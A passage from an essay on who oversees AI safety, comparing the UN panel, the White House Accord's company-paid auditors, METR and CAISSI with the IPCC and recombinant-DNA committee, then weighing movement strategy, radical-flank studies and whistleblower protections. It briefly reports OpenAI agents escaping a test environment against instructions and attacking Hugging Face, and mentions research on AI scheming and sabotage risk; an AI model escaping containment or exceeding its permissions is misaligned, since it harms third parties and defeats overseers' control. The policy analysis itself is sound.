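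The General Assembly's procedure gives poorer countries much more say than a chairman chosen in London does, and it addresses the complaint that Brazil and Mexico made about small groups of climate experts. Bengio's arrangement is quicker, and it gives a scientist who is openly worried about loss of control the final decision on the text. Neither group can force a company to disclose information, so both depend mainly on what companies and researchers choose to publish.

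### Companies that police themselves

On the day he renamed AI, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The companies promised safety controls, internal monitoring, outside audits and supervision by their own boards. Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules. Trump called it "tremendous self-policing". By November, his administration had not said how it would check whether the companies complied.

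*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and that board reviews will follow in January. Minimum standards of internal control are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start before anyone has settled what they should check.

Under the Accord, each company will choose and pay its own auditor. Companies also hire their own financial auditors, but governments license those auditors and the law sets out what they must examine. An AI auditor could lose the client by being strict and would face no official penalty for being lenient.

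METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, is an example of a more independent outside evaluator. It began as a project of the research centre that Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. It has been funded mainly by donations and says it has taken no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models. In October 2025, METR published a review of a pilot report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models. METR agreed with the company's overall assessment but disputed parts of the argument for it.

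A review like this depends on the company's cooperation. METR can publish its disagreements, but Anthropic decides what METR may examine and can refuse the same access next time. Readers also have to take a conclusion partly on trust if it rests on material the company keeps private.

### The older bodies compared

| Body | Who appoints | Who pays | Can critics publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGGG, 1986 | Three international sponsors | No regular budget; a foundation paid for workshops | Yes |
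| IPCC | Governments elect the leaders and nominate authors | Member governments | Yes, but governments approve the summaries |
| Early RAC | NIH | NIH | Yes, and a petition won a new draft |
| CAISSI | Commerce Department, with White House interference | Congress | Staff only with official permission |
| UK AI Security Institute | British ministers | British taxpayers | Staff publish some results; companies control early access |
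| *International AI Safety Report* | Britain chose the chair, who chose the writers | Mainly Britain | Yes, from evidence they can obtain |
| UN panel | General Assembly | UN | Yes, from evidence they can obtain |
| Auditors under the Accord | The company | The company | No public right to the findings |
| METR | Its own board | Mainly donors | Yes, but the company controls access |

CAISSI resembles the AGGG in that both were small groups of respected experts with hardly any money, and powerful people made the important decisions without them. But governments abandoned the AGGG because they did not control it, and participants in workshops held under its name could propose a limit on warming that embarrassed every government in the world. CAISSI's trouble comes from a government that controls it so completely that its staff can't publish a routine test report without permission.

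The UN panel is the closest equivalent to the IPCC, and it can probably write more frankly because delegates don't review its text line by line. But that may also make its findings easier to reject. Any government could dismiss the UN panel's reports, or Bengio's, on the same grounds the Department of Energy used against Villach. The United States helped design the IPCC, but it opposed the UN panel's membership from the beginning, so the panel lacks the consent of the country where most of the leading AI companies are based.

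Self-policing under the Accord resembles that of the early RAC, where David Hogness helped write rules for his own experiments. The RAC was stricter in two ways. The NIH could withhold grants from a laboratory that broke the guidelines, whereas the AI companies get their money from customers and investors. The RAC's critics could also read its draft and force it to write a new one. Outsiders could do the same with the Accord's control standards only if someone publishes them before they take effect.

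Critics of the older bodies could also see the evidence. Hansen and the IPCC disagreed about ice sheets but used the same published measurements. Rosenberg and Simon could question the NIH's mouse experiments because the researchers had reported their methods. An AI company can keep the evidence about its models private, and a scientist who thinks an outside reviewer's conclusions are too alarming or too reassuring would then need the company's permission to examine that evidence.

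## Proposals for who should have a seat in AI safety institutions

Whoever oversees AI will depend on evidence that AI companies control, and will need expert standing or public backing to request more. People who worry about AI disagree over which is more important. Some trust technical experts who work quietly with officials, while others want a mass movement or a wider range of specialists. Sceptics say policy shouldn't rest on the alarmists' premises.

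### What the field thinks it got wrong

Between March 2023 and February 2024, an interviewer asked 17 AI safety specialists what mistakes their field had made. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports the answers.

| Complaint | Specialists who raised it |
|---|---|
| Too much reliance on abstract theory | 9 |
| Too insular | 8 |
| Poor communication with the public | 6 |
| The existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind is probably bad | 5 |
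| Too much deference to a few leaders | 4 |
| Neglect of public opinion and government | 3 |
| Calling for a pause in AI development | 3 |

These are minimum counts, because not every interview covered every topic. The 17 interviewees also don't represent the field, since all of them took the risk of catastrophe at least somewhat seriously. Nobody from MIRI was available to answer the many who criticized it, though Evan Hubinger defended its theoretical work, pointing out that researchers at the time had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on.

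The specialists disagreed about how to address the public. Four thought that some campaigners pushed views that were too extreme or strange, but David Krueger thought the field was too scared to say plainly that AI might take over. Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI, suspected that the insularity was deliberate, because insiders preferred colleagues who already shared their views. Adam Gleave wanted an alliance with researchers who study bias, since both groups want independent audits and safety tests before release.

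### Quiet work with officials

Anton Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* argued in September 2025 that a mass movement would put at risk two assets the field already had, credibility with experts and public support that nobody had organized. His example is a proposal in Congress to stop American states from regulating AI, which 99 senators voted to remove. Leicht believes they voted that way because the opposition looked like genuine grass-roots anger. If donors worried about AI had spent the previous year organizing that anger, the proposal's supporters could have called it fake.

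Leicht also considers AI safety a poor subject for a movement. Movements need a fixed demand, such as leaving the European Union, but the right policy on AI keeps changing. A campaign for a pause at the level of GPT-4, for example, would already have been unworkable when he wrote. Progress is also hard to see, because nobody can directly observe a fall in the risk of extinction, whereas road-safety campaigners can count deaths and move from seat belts to speed limits. Leicht prefers narrow groups that represent a real constituency, such as Encode, a youth organization that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

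The dispute over recombinant DNA partly supports him. Roy Curtiss asked for tighter containment and got a seat on the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), and David Botstein's petition led to a new draft of the rules. But the committee had already agreed to discuss containment. Experts did much worse when powerful people didn't want their question asked. Drexler impressed Al Gore at a hearing in 1992, but he had no voter support in 2003, when a trade association asked Senate staff to drop his study. The Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases (AGGG) had six respected scientists but shut down for lack of money.

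PauseAI reports encountering the same weakness in its own lobbying. A member of the European Parliament told the group that she agreed with it but could not act without public support. PauseAI benefits from this account because it wants to supply that support, but the history of Drexler's study makes the account easy to believe.

### Jobs, children and extinction

Alex McCoy, who builds alliances with the left for the campaign group Humans First, told Transformer that Leicht's view reflects the field's "anti-politics". McCoy argues that Congress will legislate on AI, and that the organized groups that take part will decide what the law contains. John Sherman wants campaigners to start from what people already fear, such as a chatbot talking to their child or a data centre behind the school. He calls these "side roads" to the danger of extinction.

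The field needs allies. A march on Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, extinction ranked last among worries about AI in every demographic group. Leicht fears that a movement built on the other worries would drop extinction from its agenda. His opponents answer that most voters don't have extinction on their agenda now, so little would be lost.

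The possible allies also have little in common. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* cites Hollywood writers striking over AI, communities protesting against a data centre, and researchers writing reports on the singularity. McCoy thinks they share an opponent, a small set of unaccountable billionaires. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, likewise proposes concentrated power as common ground, and suggests recruiting in unions, churches and town halls.

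Extinction has so far remained on the agenda. In March 2026, teachers' and actors' unions and Christian and family groups signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), alongside PauseAI and ControlAI. *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026) reports that a bill Bernie Sanders planned with Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced research until the United States had strict safety rules, and direct the government to seek treaties.

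One order of argument seems to lead people from immediate worries about AI to worries about catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women all responded well to a story that began with jobs, children and privacy, moved on to OpenAI agents that had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, and ended with future catastrophe. Focus groups can show that people will listen to an argument, but not that it will affect their votes.

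The Cambridge inquiry into recombinant DNA is a reason to take Leicht's fear seriously. The residents kept to the easier subject of laboratory safety and left aside the question of who should control the technology. In AI, data centres and children's chatbots are easier subjects than extinction.

Gage (2026) reports in *The AI Factions* that 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against the industry in the November 2026 midterms. A company that loses such a vote can build elsewhere without changing how it trains its models. Two populist campaign funds also targeted 11 candidates for Congress, all of whom lost, though that figure counts one senator twice and Gage warns that Democrats took more than 40 House seats anyway. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, cite a poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres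 a crucial or major factor in their choice. More named other issues, including corruption and the cost of living.

### Whether radicals help moderates

Leicht also worries that protesters will discredit the experts. Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the influence of a movement's extreme groups on its moderate ones. The effect is positive if the extremists make the moderates look reasonable, and negative if they make the whole movement look unreasonable.

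Herbert Haines, who coined the term "radical flank effect", tracked how much outside supporters gave to seven American civil rights organizations between 1952 and 1970. The groups ranged from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee. Waging Nonviolence's *Radical tactics are likely to help the climate movement, not hurt it* (2022) reports that this income grew to about five to seven times its initial level around the radical protests of the early 1960s, and that the moderate groups got more of the new money than the radical ones. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped the moderates raise money.

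His data were poor. Morgan (1990) pointed out in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* that 46 per cent of the income was estimated or missing. Donors may also have given more for other reasons, such as news coverage of segregation, and totals can't separate these causes.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, avoided that problem by running two experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate change, with a total of 2,772 participants. Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The researchers made the first group's aims and tactics each either moderate or radical, and gave everyone the same description of the second group, which was moderate. In the climate experiment, a group with radical aims wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year, and one with radical tactics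 damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

Radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them but increased support for the moderate group. The moderate group's average support score rose from 5.01 to 5.25 in the first experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 on the longer scale used in the second. Both gains are small, at about a seventh of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen person who had read about radical tactics would support the moderates more strongly than one who had read about moderate tactics only about 54 per cent of the time. Radical aims had no clear effect on support for the moderates in either experiment.

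Results from other experiments differ on how far the benefit extends. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a test on a representative sample of 8,001 French people. Reading about extreme protests did not make them more favorable to a moderate group, and it lowered their support for climate policies such as a carbon tax. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, tested the responses of 485 people to a British campus protest and 455 to an American campaign against fracking. Radicals raised support for moderates in the British case, but in the American case they only reduced support for themselves. A study described in Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) found that extreme tactics hurt the activists without reducing support for the wider cause.

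Simpson and colleagues admit that their participants read about the two groups one soon after the other, which would sharpen the contrast and may explain some of the difference. They also expect the benefit to shrink or reverse if opponents persuade the public that the two groups are really the same.

Yudkowsky and PauseAI have radical aims but use books, speeches and lawful protest, so the experiments suggest that they should have little effect on how the public sees moderate campaigners. Attacks like the petrol bomb thrown at Sam Altman's house could do more harm, since the French results suggest that violence can reduce support for a movement's policies. Leicht adds that moderates benefit only if people can tell them apart from the radicals, which is hard when both have the same donors. This probably explains why the Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman so quickly. The experiments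 measured public sympathy, but none tested whether officials become more willing to give moderates a seat.

### Wider expertise, on the model of nanotechnology

Andrew Maynard, who co-chaired a US government working group on nanotechnology's health and environmental effects, thinks AI should learn from that field. In The Conversation, he and a co-author credit nanotechnology's success partly to the educators, activists and scholars from other subjects who worked with researchers on standards and safety. A 2003 act strengthened the government's commitment to involving these groups, and federally funded centres on nanotechnology and society followed. They contrast this with AI, where the White House mostly consulted chief executives and Senate hearings favoured technical experts. They argue that people who don't know the details of a technology can still understand its implications.

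The article discusses gray goo but never mentions Drexler. It praises an Act from which Congress dropped the study of molecular manufacturing. So officials consulted widely about nanoparticles while refusing to ask whether the field's most alarming idea was possible. It is also hard to know how much the consultation helped, because most of the research was ordinary materials science that might have prospered anyway.

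Maynard's argument is stronger as a case for improving the evidence. Transformer describes AI safety researchers who share donors, offices and friends, and who often publish on their own forum without formal review. In 2025, one team compared research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with ape-language experiments from 50 years earlier, and warned that worried researchers may read too much into a model's behaviour, as the earlier researchers had with apes. A psychologist on a review panel might notice that sooner than another AI researcher. The history of recombinant DNA supports the point. Few specialists in epidemics attended Asilomar, and two years later a meeting of such specialists produced some of the best evidence that escaped laboratory bacteria were unlikely to spread disease.

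### When the premises are in doubt

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the alarmists' premises. In "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that people will stay in control. They object to drastic policies that make sense only if the alarmists are right, but they don't propose to bar alarmists from anything.

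Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero. They think research could reduce this uncertainty. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the matter. For now, Narayanan and Kapoor see neither a record of similar events nor a precise model from which to calculate a probability for AI. They therefore regard a figure like Christiano's 15 per cent as a personal judgement, and think a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They add that limiting powerful AI to a few licensed companies would concentrate power, which worries them more than runaway machines.

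Recombinant DNA partly supports them. The founders' worst fear was speculative in their sense, and experiments largely settled it within about five years, though scientists did those experiments while strict rules were in force. Ozone is a harder case for them. In 1975 DuPont dismissed Rowland's chemistry as a hypothesis, and a year later a committee of the National Academy of Sciences backed him. A government that waits until no reasonable person disagrees may wait too long, especially when a company pays for some of the disagreement.

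Events have also weakened one of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments. They expected a misbehaving system to fail in low-stakes tests, so that developers would shut it down and redesign it before anyone trusted it with higher-stakes work. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another got out of a test environment and took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Phillips reports that the agents had explicit instructions not to use the internet. The failure did come during a test, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, but it harmed another company.

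Drexler would have fared better under this proposal than he did with Congress. Governments would fund more research on risks, and researchers with opposing views would design studies together. An alarmist could therefore have a seat and a research budget, but could not impose restrictions on people who reject the alarmist's premise.

### Rules that protect dissent

The choice of members matters less if an institution's rules protect whoever disagrees. The most obvious rule is to reserve seats for critics, but a single seat does little. Jonathan King feared that a lone left-winger at Asilomar would only make the meeting look open, and Sheldon Krimsky's later place on the RAC did not stop it relaxing the guidelines. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, provides for a 14-member consortium with three seats for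 labour organizations and three for ethicists, consumer advocates and similar groups, and these six members would be harder to ignore than one. However, the consortium's job is to plan a public computing centre, so its members would not decide whether a model is safe to release.

Lay members have a mixed record. The RAC's lay members changed little, but the Cambridge residents produced rules that lasted for decades. The residents conducted the whole inquiry themselves and reported to a council that could turn their advice into law, whereas the RAC's lay members joined scientists who had already set the terms. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force gives outsiders a smaller role than either, since it only consults them.

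Publishing a minority report takes almost no resources. Andrew Lewis used one to sway his panel at Asilomar. The IPCC might have avoided some confusion in 2007 if worried glaciologists had been able to print a short dissent beside its sea-level range. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes how the Super Intelligence Force used its first meeting to commission a report on AI's risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. That report would be a good place to allow published dissents.

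Companies need such a rule even more. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the bar for publishing claims about AI's benefits was "much, much lower" than for discussing its downsides. California's Act requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, but not to include objections from their own staff. A member friendly to industry could use a dissent to make a solid finding look doubtful, but readers would at least see the argument and who was making it.

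Protected funding might have saved the AGGG. The Human Genome Project is a better model because the law reserved part of its budget for research on social effects. The House bill on CAISSI would write the centre's duties into law, but Congress would still set its budget each year. Protected funding also would not have kept Collin Burns in his post as director or restored the centre's right to publish.

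Campaigners who take money from AI companies are also vulnerable, because a company that oversight would restrict can stop giving. Anthropic, for example, gave $40 million to the nonprofit behind Public First, a network of campaign funds that backs AI safety. *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026) warns campaigners not to expect help from any leading AI company once substantial limits on its power are at stake. The author advises a rival group that attacks the industry's money, which may have motivated the warning, but it is still sensible.

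Legal protection for employees who warn of risks has the widest support. Narayanan and Kapoor list it among the policies that would help whichever side is right, and Leicht counts it among the modest reforms that safety advocates already pursue. Such protection is needed because, as *Big Picture AI Safety* notes, contracts limit what some former employees can say about AI companies, in some cases for life.

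California's Act forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and it defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Timnit Gebru's paper on language models would not have qualified as a protected report. In May 2025, senators from both parties introduced a broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. As introduced, it also covered contractors and former employees, and would have stopped companies from using contracts to remove the protection.

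California's protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to act, but not reports to journalists. An employee who warned the public, as early alarmists by definition do, would still be taking the risk that Gebru took.
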